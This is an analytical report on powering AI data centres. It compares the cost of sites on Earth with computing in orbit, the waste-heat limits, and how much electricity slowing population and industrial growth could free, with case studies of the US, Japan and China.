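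### Whether the easy sites go first

A more modest version of Musk's argument is that sites on Earth will keep getting more expensive. Philip Johnston, the founder of Starcloud, a company that builds data centres in orbit, makes this case in *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He argues that each additional data centre on Earth costs more than the last because developers use the easiest sites first, while each additional one in space costs less because factories and rockets become cheaper to run as volume grows. At some point, space therefore becomes the cheaper option. Johnston said that if he had a trillion dollars to spend on AI computing, he would put all of it in space, though he has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

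The first half of the argument is plausible. Nishball and colleagues divide the supply of power on Earth into layers, each of which developers turn to as the previous one runs out:

| Source of power | Infrastructure cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Grid connections | $12–15 million |
| Converted sites and land that already has power | $10–15 million |
| Generators on site | $15–20 million |
| New factories and workers to make more power equipment | Over $20 million |

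The worry that Earth lacks enough sites to power AI has been compared to fears in the 1970s that oil production was close to a geological limit. As oil prices rose, companies drilled in more difficult places, technology improved and supply kept growing. Power for AI could likewise become more expensive without running out.

How much more the next site would cost depends on what makes it worse. Land is a small part of the cost. A solar farm that averages 1 GW covers about 19,000 acres, which would cost $190 million at $10,000 an acre, or 0.4% of the cost of the data centre. At $100,000 an acre, land would add about 4%. A site with a quarter less sunshine would need a third more panels, which would add about 2% at Forethought's prices.

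Remote deserts are therefore affordable if the data centre is built there too. The developer then needs a fibre-optic cable instead of a long power line, and even the ring of cable in Epoch AI's 23-site example would cost only about 1% as much as a gigawatt data centre. Patel estimates that running a task in orbit delays answers by up to 50 milliseconds. A remote desert would add no more delay than that, so a task that can run in orbit can usually run in a desert. Workers, spare parts and sometimes water would cost more to bring to a desert than to a city, but much less than to orbit.

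Building abroad greatly increases the choice of sites. Solar farms supplying a terawatt would cover less than 1% of the Sahara. But a company that builds abroad has to trust the host government with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its own government has to let it export them. These risks rule out some countries and make others more expensive, but probably don't rule out every sunny country.

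Local opposition is the best reason to think that usable sites could become scarce. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that residents had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US data-centre projects by mid-2025. That sum would pay for about 2 GW of advanced AI data centres. Amanda Peterson Corio, who is responsible for powering Google's data centres, also considers permits a bigger problem on Earth than power, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*.

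The reader who commented on Patel's post describes how this could raise costs. The first 45 square miles might be flat, sunny and politically easy, while the next would have less sun, more lawsuits and longer power lines. The reader thinks space might be competitive by 500 GW. Delay is the expensive part, since losing a year can cost far more than the land. But a developer can seek permission in many places at once and needs approval in only some of them. Opposition would set a firm limit only if it spread to most of the places with good sites.

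### What computing in orbit would cost

The option of computing in orbit also limits how much a shortage of sites on Earth could raise the cost of computing. If computing in orbit cost 30% more than it does on Earth today, developers would start moving there once scarcity had raised costs on Earth by 30%. They could move only the work that satellites can do, and only as fast as rockets can launch the satellites.

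Forethought compared the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years in six scenarios. All six include the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware and differ only in their other costs.

| Scenario | Total for five years | Excluding computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, off-grid without reliance on gas | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
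| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Computing in orbit costs the same as on Earth when launches cost about $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 today. At $250, orbit is 28% more expensive than using a grid connection on Earth, and at $50 it is 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth. The savings are limited because computing hardware accounts for most of the cost in both places. The scenarios with cheaper launches also assume lighter equipment, so the table slightly overstates the effect of launch prices alone.

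Johnston's break-even launch price is higher, at about $500 per kilogram, and rises towards $1,000 as land with permits becomes more expensive. He compares the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of land, batteries and extra panels on Earth. Forethought gets $250 when it compares only the cost of continuous solar power. Its $100 figure covers the whole data centre, including computers that nobody can repair in orbit.

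Four assumptions largely decide Forethought's result.

**The cost of launch.** Forethought estimates that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, costs $90 million to build, including $60 million for the booster that lifts it off the ground. If the whole rocket flies ten times and each flight costs another $5 million to operate, the total is $14 million per flight, or $93 per kilogram with 150 tonnes of cargo. If SpaceX threw the rocket away after each flight, the cost would be about $475 per kilogram.

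Technicians can replace broken chips on Earth but not in orbit, where the solar panels and radiators that served a failed chip also go to waste. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power fails each year, or 38% over five years, and raises the cost of everything except the chips by 38% to compensate. Musk expects fewer failures because operators can find the faulty chips by running them on the ground first. Patel points out that the chips, the most expensive part of the system, then sit idle while workers pack them into a satellite and launch it.

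A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator at 20°C emits about 630 watts per square metre, so radiating a gigawatt takes about 1.6 km² of radiator. Forethought expects new designs to remove at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as the radiators on the International Space Station, but nobody has flown the new designs at this scale. With the station's design and a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the cost per gigawatt would rise by $3.5 billion, enough to make computing in orbit more expensive than computing on grid power. Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit.

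Forethought uses present prices for building on Earth. Parity would come sooner if Johnston is right that good sites are running out, and later if panels and batteries keep getting cheaper.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an independent analysis by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that a satellite needs 34 to 59 kg of equipment for each kilowatt of computing, and assumes that comparable infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, orbit can compete only if building and launching the spacecraft together cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The costs of communications, operations and failures lower that limit further. Johnston's planned satellites would weigh only about 15 kg per kilowatt, less than half Turyshev's lowest estimate.

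Most analysts expect satellites to handle inference before training. Laser links between widely spaced satellites carry too little data for a frontier training run. Google has proposed flying 81 satellites in close formation to get around this, but Patel calculates that such a group would have only about 15 MW of tightly connected computing.

### When orbit might become competitive

Forethought expects orbital data centres to match today's costs on Earth within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship's development goes well, though it doubts they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to cost the same as on Earth in about 2040. They estimate that an hour of computing on one chip now costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, after allowing for failures. In their central case, the gap shrinks to about 30% by the early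 2030s.

The two models may disagree less than their dates suggest. Nishball and colleagues cite SpaceX's target launch price of $250 per kilogram, and at that price Forethought also finds orbit nearly 30% more expensive than a grid connection. Much of the disagreement is probably about how soon prices will fall further. In Nishball and colleagues' "Elon Musk" scenario, new data-centre construction on Earth peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades while chip production keeps growing. Costs in orbit and on Earth are then nearly equal by the early 2030s, partly because scarcity raises costs on Earth. The scenario assumes Musk's premise about power on Earth, so it is not evidence for that premise.

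Other estimates vary widely. Deutsche Bank's analysts, as 龙 reports in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心*, estimate that costs other than chips are now six times as high in orbit as on Earth, and will be 1.2 times as high in 2029 and 0.6 times as high in 2032. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) reviews four independent models, which estimate that computing costs roughly 1.5 to more than three times as much in orbit as on Earth. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's plans. Corio puts the cost at up to 100 times that on Earth, although Google is itself testing AI chips in orbit.

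Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, after Forethought published its model, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. On its next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time. SpaceX lost the booster on that flight after a low-fuel alarm, though it had caught boosters three times before. Launching for $100 per kilogram would require each booster and upper stage to fly about ten times. SpaceX has reflown boosters on two occasions but has not yet shown that it can do so quickly (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, 2026).

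The number of launches is another obstacle. US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. At Turyshev's weight of 40 kg per kilowatt, these could put about 0.5 GW of computing into orbit each year, less than half the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. With satellites as light as Johnston's, they could put up about 1.5 GW. Musk is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, or more than one an hour, which would deliver 38 to 100 GW. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, under the name Starmind. SpaceX hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026), but the licence gives it until November 2033.

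Space also has a limited number of good sites. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that low Earth orbit can safely hold between 100,000 and a little over a million satellites, and the dawn-dusk orbits that suit data centres are a small part of that region. If each satellite supplied 200 kilowatts, as Johnston plans, a million would supply 200 GW. Reaching a terawatt would take much larger satellites or higher orbits. Orbit might relieve a shortage of sites on Earth in the 2030s, but present designs would make it hard to supply the terawatts that Musk says only space can provide.

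### Waste heat

Heat is the firmest physical limit on power use on Earth. Almost all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings, however efficient their machines are. Some of this warming would occur even if nobody burned fossil fuels.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a simple formula for the warming by balancing the energy that Earth's surface gains and loses:

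warming ≈ T × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S)

Here T is the average surface temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero. Q is the waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre. Taking 0.1°C as a noticeable amount of warming, the calculation is:

1. One watt per square metre warms the surface by 288 ÷ (0.7 × 1,361), or about 0.30°C.
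2. Warming of 0.1°C therefore takes about 0.33 watts per square metre.
3. Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is about 170 TW.

| Waste heat | Comparison | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | All the energy people use now | 0.01°C |
| 170 TW | 46 times the world's electricity generation | 0.1°C |
| 1,700 TW | About 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 1°C |
| 12,000 TW | About 7% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 7°C |

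The last row comes from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), whose estimate matches the formula. Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere.

The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations for industrial regions, which gave 20% to 50% more warming. Climate scientists expect greenhouse gases to eventually warm the planet by about 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. If waste heat had the same effect, about 60 TW would be enough to warm it by 0.1°C.

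How much electricity corresponds to a given amount of heat depends on the source. Nuclear power releases about three units of heat for every unit of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used, so 170 TW of heat corresponds to only 57 TW of nuclear electricity. Solar panels use sunlight that already reaches Earth, but they are darker than most ground and absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. If the panels reflect 10% of sunlight, convert 20% to electricity and replace a surface that reflects 30%, the extra heat roughly equals the electricity generated. Solar farms generating 170 TW would also cover about 13 million km², or 9% of the world's land, so land would become a serious constraint at a similar scale to heat.

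AI's present use, about 18 GW, is far below these levels. A terawatt of solar-powered computing on the ground would warm Earth by less than a hundredth of a degree, even with strong feedbacks. AI's use would reach 170 TW after 13 years of annual doubling, or after about 41 years at the 25% annual growth that the IEA expects for AI-focused data centres until 2030. The cost of the hardware would almost certainly end such growth first. If the growth continued, Musk would be right that computing had to leave Earth, since satellites can radiate their heat directly into space. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out that power collected in orbit and beamed down would still heat the planet.

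## How much electricity the end of population and industrial growth would free

If population and industry stopped growing, the power plants no longer needed for that growth could easily cover the increase in demand that energy forecasters expect from data centres by 2030. But they would meet AI's needs for only a few years if its power use doubled every year.

### Population, income and electricity

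Electricity use is the product of three quantities:

electricity use = population × income per person × electricity per unit of income

Income here means economic output. When each quantity changes by a few percent a year, their growth rates add up to roughly the growth rate of electricity use. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* reports that electricity use grew by 2.8% a year over the past decade and forecasts growth of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. World population grew by about 1% a year over the decade, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN data, gives 0.83% for 2026. The table assumes world output grows by 3% a year in both periods, close to the recent rate.

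| Annual growth | 2015–2025 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Income per person | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Electricity per unit of income | −0.2% | 0.6% |
| Electricity use | 2.8% | 3.6% |

By this calculation, population growth accounts for a little over a third of the past decade's growth in electricity use and less than a quarter of the growth forecast to 2030. Both shares are too high, because the calculation assumes that each additional person uses the world average, and most of these people live in countries where consumption is much lower.

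| Place | Electricity use in 2025 | Use per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4,000 TWh | 12,000 kWh |
| China | 9,500 TWh | 6,800 kWh |
| European Union | 2,600 TWh | 5,800 kWh |
| World | 28,600 TWh | 3,500 kWh |
| India | About 1,600 TWh | 1,100 kWh |

The IEA forecasts growth for the United States and India in both percent and terawatt-hours, so each country's total can be calculated from the two figures. Africans use roughly 500 to 600 kWh per person, less than Indians.

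World population rose by about 800 million in the past decade. If the additional people used as much electricity as the average Indian, they would account for about 900 TWh of the decade's 7,000 TWh of growth, or an eighth. This estimate is rough, since some of them live in rich countries. Migration can also raise electricity use without changing world population. Someone who moves from India to the United States and lives like an average American uses about 11,000 kWh more a year.

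A country's electricity use can rise even as its population falls. China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, according to *Will falling populations reshape energy demand?*, an outlook by Flowers, Thompson and colleagues from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. China's electricity use still rose by 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, which was more than half of the world's increase.

### When population might stop growing

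The most widely used projections come from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). In its main projection, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. Even if that number fell to the replacement level immediately, the population would keep growing for decades, because higher birth rates in the past made the generation now having children much larger than the one dying of old age. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the growth expected by 2054, or 1.4 billion people, to this age structure.

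The UN also publishes a low variant, which assumes half a child fewer per woman than the main projection. In this variant, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the world is already close to that path. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they argue that world fertility has probably fallen below replacement this year for the first time in history. In the UN's main projection, it stays above 2.1 births per woman until around 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The two economists expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

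| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, main projection | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s |
| UN, low variant | 8.9 billion | 2053 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | About 9 billion | Around 2056 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a later and higher peak than any of these, 10.6 billion in 2092.

The UN and the two economists disagree partly about how many children are being born now. In 37 countries with recent data, births fell short of the UN's projection by about 1.65 million, or 9.3%. Births in 2024 were below the UN's forecast in 33 of the 37, according to La Nación's *La carambola a tres bandas de la economía del cambio demográfico*.

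They also disagree about how far fertility will recover. The UN Population Division assumes a slight recovery where women have fewer than two children on average. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery at most, as women who postponed having children have them later. They separated the worldwide trend in fertility since 1950 from the trends of 236 countries and territories. The worldwide component peaked in 1978, and country-specific trends now drive the decline. Of those, 219 are downward and none is levelling off. The economists know of nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to 2.1.

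There is also a smaller disagreement about replacement fertility. The usual figure of 2.1 births per woman applies to rich countries, where nearly all children survive to adulthood. The two economists put the global figure at about 2.20, so population starts to shrink at a higher birth rate than people usually assume.

The missing births are good evidence that the UN's next projection will be lower, but weaker evidence for a peak in the 2050s, because the timing of the peak depends heavily on Africa, where birth records are often poor. Africa's population could grow from 1.55 billion in 2025 to 2.47 billion in 2050, according to Мой ГОРОД's *Население Земли приблизится к 10 миллиардам*, which reports figures from the French demographic institute INED. That increase is nearly two-thirds of the world population growth in the UN's main projection. The average African woman still has almost four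 children, and a slightly faster or slower decline in that number would change the world total by hundreds of millions.

The UN has a mixed record of projecting population. In 1984 it projected the date of the eight-billionth birth to within a few months, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter about the UN. But it has repeatedly lowered its long-range projections. In 2019 it expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 it lowered this to just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

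In October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest. The UN had planned a new edition for 2026 but postponed it to 2027 because of budget cuts, according to [Re]Group.

The dispute over future population matters less for electricity than for pensions or schools. The UN's main projection for 2060 is 10.0 billion people, and its low variant is about 8.9 billion. If the extra 1.1 billion people each used as much electricity as the average Indian does today, they would use 1,200 TWh a year, about one year's growth in world demand at the rate forecast to 2030. If they each used twice today's world average, they would use 7,700 TWh a year, or about seven years' growth. Either saving from the lower population would take more than three decades to build up.

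### When countries finish industrialising

A country uses steel and cement fastest while it is building its first motorways, apartment blocks and factories. After that, it mostly replaces what wears out.

An imaginary country of 100 million people that builds up a stock of 10 tonnes of steel per person over 30 years needs 33 million tonnes a year while the stock is growing. Once the stock stops growing, replacing worn-out steel takes only 20 million tonnes a year if steel lasts 50 years on average. If the population also shrinks by 1% a year, the country can let its stock shrink too, and it needs only about 10 million tonnes a year. Scrap from old buildings and cars supplies much of that.

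Electricity use doesn't fall in step with tonnage, though, because the materials differ:

- **Aluminium** takes about 14,000 kWh per tonne to make from ore and about a twentieth as much energy to recycle.
- **Steel** made from ore in a blast furnace gets most of its energy from coal. Melting scrap in an electric furnace takes several hundred kilowatt-hours per tonne, so recycling saves energy overall but can raise electricity use.
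- **Cement** needs mostly heat from burning fuel, and only about 100 kWh of electricity per tonne.

Aluminium would therefore free the most electricity per tonne by far. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year from ore draws about 0.8 GW continuously, close to the computing load of OpenAI's site in Abilene. A closed smelter is also an unusually good place for a data centre because it already has a grid connection.

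Rich countries have already been through most of this. Their electricity demand stagnated for 15 years, which the IEA attributes to more efficient equipment and changes in industry. This is limited evidence about the world as a whole, because rich countries moved some of their factories abroad, mainly to China, and part of the demand went with them. Their consumption also mostly levelled off instead of falling, so they freed little of the electricity they already used. Industry in the European Union did cut its electricity use by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, but only because an energy crisis forced factories to produce less.

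China is partway through the same change. Its cement output has fallen by more than a quarter since 2014, and its steel output peaked in 2020. Even so, industry accounted for half of the growth in Chinese electricity use over the past five years, as factories making batteries, solar panels and electronics expanded. Although China is much poorer than the European Union, it uses more electricity per person because it makes so much of what the rest of the world buys.

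The IEA expects Chinese electricity demand to grow by about 520 TWh a year until 2030. If industry continues to account for half of that growth, it will add 260 TWh a year, more than twice the expected growth in demand from all the world's data centres. Industry in India should add nearly 40 TWh a year, and industry in the European Union about 10. The end of industrial growth in these three places would free roughly 310 TWh a year.

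India and Africa could use all of that and much more. The table shows how much electricity they would need in 2050, given INED's population projections, if each person used as much as the average person in India or China does now.

| | Population in 2050 | At India's present use per person | At China's present use per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.68 billion | 1,800 TWh | 11,400 TWh |
| Africa | 2.47 billion | 2,700 TWh | 16,800 TWh |

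At China's level, the two together would use about as much electricity as the whole world does today. The level of use per person affects the total far more than any plausible change in population. Pielke makes a similar point about energy in general in *Does Peak Population Mean Peak Energy?* More than 1.3 billion Indians live below the world's average income and energy use, and their governments will pursue growth whatever happens to the birth rate.

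India may never need as much electricity as China, because homes and services have driven half of its recent growth in demand and industry only about a third. Even if it does, demand growth of 6.4% a year, the rate the IEA expects until 2030, would not bring India to China's present use per person until the late 2050s. Industrialisation could therefore continue for as long as population growth, or longer.

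### How much electricity slower growth would free

The IEA forecasts that world electricity consumption will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with 700 TWh a year over the past decade. This forecast starts from a 2025 total of 28,200 TWh. The IEA has since raised that total to 28,600 TWh in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), but expects similar growth for the next two years.

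If data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, it will grow by an average of 93 TWh a year, or 103 TWh if it reaches the 1,000 TWh in the IEA's newer projection. All other users together add about ten times as much each year, so slowing their growth by a tenth would free enough electricity to cover all the growth in data centres. On Gartner's higher forecast, data centres add about 150 TWh a year, and other users' growth would have to slow by about a sixth to cover it.

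| What stops growing | Electricity freed each year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of growth outside data centres | 100 TWh | 11 GW |
| World population | 75–240 TWh | 9–27 GW |
| Industry in China, India and the EU | 310 TWh | 35 GW |
| Everything except data centres | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW |

The range for population depends on whether the 69 million people now added each year would use as much electricity as the average Indian or as much as the world average. These amounts accumulate, so if electricity use outside data centres stopped growing for five years and suppliers kept building at the forecast rate, 570 GW would be free by the end. That is more than 30 times what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Even a modest slowdown in other users' growth would therefore make room for the AI growth that energy forecasters expect.

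The next table shows how long each supply would last if AI's use of electricity doubled every year, as the power of the largest training runs has done. It starts from the 18 GW that AI-focused data centres used on average in 2025.

| Electricity available to AI | Average power | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Present use plus a tenth of others' growth for five years | 75 GW | 2.1 |
| Present use plus all of others' growth for five years | 590 GW | 5.0 |
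| All the electricity the world now uses | 3,300 GW | 7.5 |
| Twice the electricity the world now uses | 6,600 GW | 8.5 |

If the AI industry had its own electricity supply as large as the world's present consumption, it could double its use only once more even if everyone else gave up electricity.

The freed electricity would last longer if AI's electricity use grew more slowly. At 25% a year, the rate the IEA expects for AI-focused data centres until 2030, AI's use would double about every three years. But if that growth continued after 2030, AI's use would equal the world's present electricity consumption by about 2048, before population peaks in either the UN's low variant or Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection.

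A falling population could free electricity that people already use, as well as slowing growth in demand. In the UN's low variant, population shrinks by about 0.5% a year between 2053 and 2100. At today's consumption per person, this would free about 17 GW a year, nearly as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That would be useful for an industry of today's size, but it would not be available for three decades.

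Japan is the best existing example of such a decline. Its population has been falling since 2010, and Pielke notes that its total energy use and its energy use per person have fallen too. Because use per person fell, the shrinking population can't fully explain the drop in total use. Japan also shut down all its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which gave people a strong reason to save electricity.

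### Cooling, cars and heating

A smaller population will use less electricity only if consumption per person doesn't rise much. Two trends push consumption per person up, even where population is flat or falling. People with rising incomes buy appliances they couldn't afford before, and people at all incomes are switching from machines that burn fuel to electric ones.

Air conditioning is the clearest case of the first trend. Pielke cites IEA projections that the number of units worldwide will more than double over the next 25 years. In India, the IEA expects cooling to account for over 20% of the growth in electricity demand until 2030. Hot weather also concentrates demand in a few weeks of the year. India's peak load rose from 162 GW in 2017 to 250 GW in 2024, and electricity that other users free up in winter would not relieve a shortage in June.

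The second trend, the shift towards electricity, is larger. The IEA expects electricity use to grow at least 2.5 times as fast as energy use overall. If the two grew at the same rate, electricity use would rise by at most 1.4% a year instead of 3.6%, so the shift accounts for at least three-fifths of the forecast growth. Electric vehicles, heat pumps and electrified factories contribute more to the shift than data centres do. In the European Union, where population is hardly growing, electric vehicles alone should add more than 100 TWh by 2030.

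Switching to an electric car and a heat pump can more than triple a household's electricity use. Suppose a family uses 3,000 kWh a year for lights and appliances, heats its house with gas and drives a petrol car. An electric car might add 2,500 kWh a year and a heat pump 4,000, for a total of 9,500 kWh. If every household made the same change, the number of households would have to fall by more than two-thirds to return household electricity use to its original level.

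Flowers and colleagues at Wood Mackenzie, which sells its analysis to energy companies and investors, expect the world's total energy use to peak in 2035 at 8% above today's level and return close to that level by 2060. They expect electricity use to double by 2060, to 71,000 TWh. Both can happen because electric motors and heat pumps need much less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. The forecast's starting figure for electricity, about 35,500 TWh, is well above the IEA's, so its growth rate is more informative than its total.

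The UN's main projection is 10.0 billion people in 2060, so 71,000 TWh would be about 7,100 kWh per person. If 8.9 billion people each used the same amount, the total would be about 63,000 TWh, still nearly 80% above Wood Mackenzie's figure for today. Flowers and colleagues likewise conclude that most of the forces raising energy demand would remain even if the population forecast were much lower. A smaller population might also be poorer or richer per person than they assume, which could affect demand more than the number of people.

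Electrification will eventually stop adding to demand too, because once nearly every car and boiler is electric, new ones will only replace old ones. But electricity supplied only 21% of the energy that the world's consumers used in 2025, and the IEA expects 24% in 2030. At that pace, it would not supply half until about 2070.

### Where the electricity would be

World totals also don't show where electricity would be freed. A data centre in Virginia cannot directly use electricity that a Japanese town or a Chinese steelworks no longer needs, because no power lines connect North America with Asia or Europe. Within a country, power lines can move some of it. India's five regional grids have been linked since 2013, and more than 120 GW can now be sent between them.

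The one-tenth calculation comes out very differently for the United States alone. The IEA expects American electricity use to grow by 420 TWh over five years, half of it from data centres. All other growth in electricity use would have to stop to free as much as data centres will add. Berkeley Lab forecasts that American data centres will add about 415 TWh over the same period. Freeing that much would also require other users to cut their present consumption. Population trends won't free much electricity, since the UN expects immigration to keep the American population growing past 2054.

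Slower growth would free far more electricity in China. A tenth of the country's forecast growth in consumption over five years is 260 TWh, about half of the consumption that all the world's data centres are likely to add. That electricity would come from slower industrial growth, because the falling population has a much smaller effect. The UN expects China to lose 46.5 million people over the next decade, according to [Re]Group. At today's consumption per person, this would free about another 30 TWh each year, while total consumption is forecast to grow by 520 TWh a year.

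Developers can partly avoid the problem by building data centres where electricity becomes available and serving customers elsewhere. American chip export restrictions rule out much of this in China, which leaves places such as Japan, Italy and eastern Europe.

However, spare electricity in a region does not guarantee a quick connection. The IEA expects the European Union's electricity use to stay below its 2021 level until at least 2028, so many of its power plants and lines once served more demand than they do now. Yet the data centres already planned in Denmark and Finland would need more power than the grids there can deliver.

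## How slow growth affects the ability to build power supply

An end to growth in electricity demand from homes and factories would free electricity for AI only if suppliers kept building at the forecast rate. But suppliers build because they expect customers, and they would lose most of their orders unless AI developers replaced those orders at the same time.

Stagnation also frees up capacity. Equipment makers have shorter queues, some power plants stand idle, and closed smelters and mills leave sites with large grid connections. These sites can stay useful for decades, but skilled workers find other jobs within a few years.

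### What happens to orders when growth stops

If a country has 1,000 GW of power plants that each last 40 years, and demand has long grown by 3% a year, it needs 30 GW of new plants next year to meet growth and about 13 GW to replace old ones. Replacement is the smaller part because the plants now wearing out were built when the country had less than a third of its present capacity.

If growth stops, orders for generating capacity fall by about 70%, from 43 GW to 13 GW. If demand had been growing by 6.5% a year, as it did in China over the past decade, orders would fall by more than 90%. In practice the fall would be smaller, because solar panels and batteries wear out sooner and some countries replace coal plants early.

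If other demand for electricity stopped growing, AI would benefit at first. Builders could still produce 43 GW a year, 30 GW of it available to any buyer, and the queue for turbines would shrink. But companies don't keep factories and crews for long without orders. General Electric's turbine shipments, for example, eventually fell by more than 80% after the gas boom of 2001. AI would benefit most if its own demand rose just as other demand stopped growing.

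The United States, Japan and China show how differently this can go.

| Country | Population | Past growth in electricity use | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Growing | 0.1% a year, 2005–2020 | Close to 2% a year to 2030 |
| Japan | Falling | −0.5% a year, 2014–2025 | 0.5% a year to 2035 |
| China | Falling | 6.5% a year, 2016–2025 | 4.9% a year to 2030 |

### The United States after two flat decades

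American electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2020, even though population and economic output rose (Jaffe 2025, *Electricity demand to set a record*). It then grew by 0.8% a year between 2020 and 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). In 2025, generation rose by 2.8% to a record 4,430 TWh (Peterson 2026, *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*).

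Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" during this lull. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, that utilities had spare capacity because they had expanded so much in the 1980s and 1990s. Power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, more than three times as long as in 2005.

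Lost practice explains only part of this. Works in Progress also blames the rules for connecting to the grid, which regulators wrote in the early 2000s. They chose a first-come, first-served queue that cost almost nothing to join, which seemed fair while there was capacity for everyone. Once capacity ran short, speculative projects filled the queue because of the same rule. Slow growth contributed to this problem too, since nobody had much reason to fix the rule until demand returned.

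Texas is evidence that Americans can still build power supply quickly. Its grid operator lets new plants connect before all the upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when the lines are full. Maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to almost 30 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. Texas is a favourable case, though, because its electricity use is growing unusually fast. Solar farms and batteries are also easier to build than the long power lines and large gas plants that have the worst delays.

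Past growth in US electricity use is another reason to think the loss is temporary. Use grew by 5% a year or more at times between the 1950s and the 1970s, as households bought refrigerators and air conditioners. Growth is now forecast to be less than half as fast, although each percentage point requires more construction because the grid is larger.

### Japan's long decline

Japan's electricity use has fallen along with its population. The figures below come from OCCTO's *全国及び供給区域ごとの需要想定（2026年度）* (2026), the yearly forecast of the organisation that coordinates Japan's grids. Years are fiscal years, which start in April, and the 2025 consumption figures are estimates.

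| | 2014 | 2025 | 2035 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households and small users | 311 TWh | 293 TWh | 277 TWh |
| Offices, shops and other commercial users | 205 TWh | 193 TWh | 195 TWh |
| Industry, including most new data centres | 335 TWh | 317 TWh | 374 TWh |
| Total | 851 TWh | 803 TWh | 846 TWh |
| Peak demand | 156.9 GW | 158.8 GW | 164.6 GW |

Japan's electricity consumption fell by 47 TWh in eleven years, equivalent to an average of 5.4 GW. Peak demand still rose by almost 2 GW. The country therefore burned less fuel but needed as many power plants as before to meet demand on the hottest afternoons. A data centre that runs around the clock also needs power on those afternoons, so the fall in consumption freed much less than 5.4 GW of capacity for AI.

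Tokyo's power reserves are thin. TEPCO Power Grid's *電力広域的運営推進機関における供給計画の取りまとめについて* (2026) shows that the expected shortfall in its area, which includes the capital, exceeds the reliability standard in five of the six years from 2026 to 2031. In 2028, the worst year, the shortfall equals about 11 minutes without power at full demand, compared with a standard of about three minutes. This leaves little room for large new customers, though it is hardly a crisis.

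Spare capacity also appears away from where demand is growing. OCCTO expects that by 2035 peak demand will fall by about 0.4 GW on the island of Shikoku and rise by 4.4 GW in the Tokyo area.

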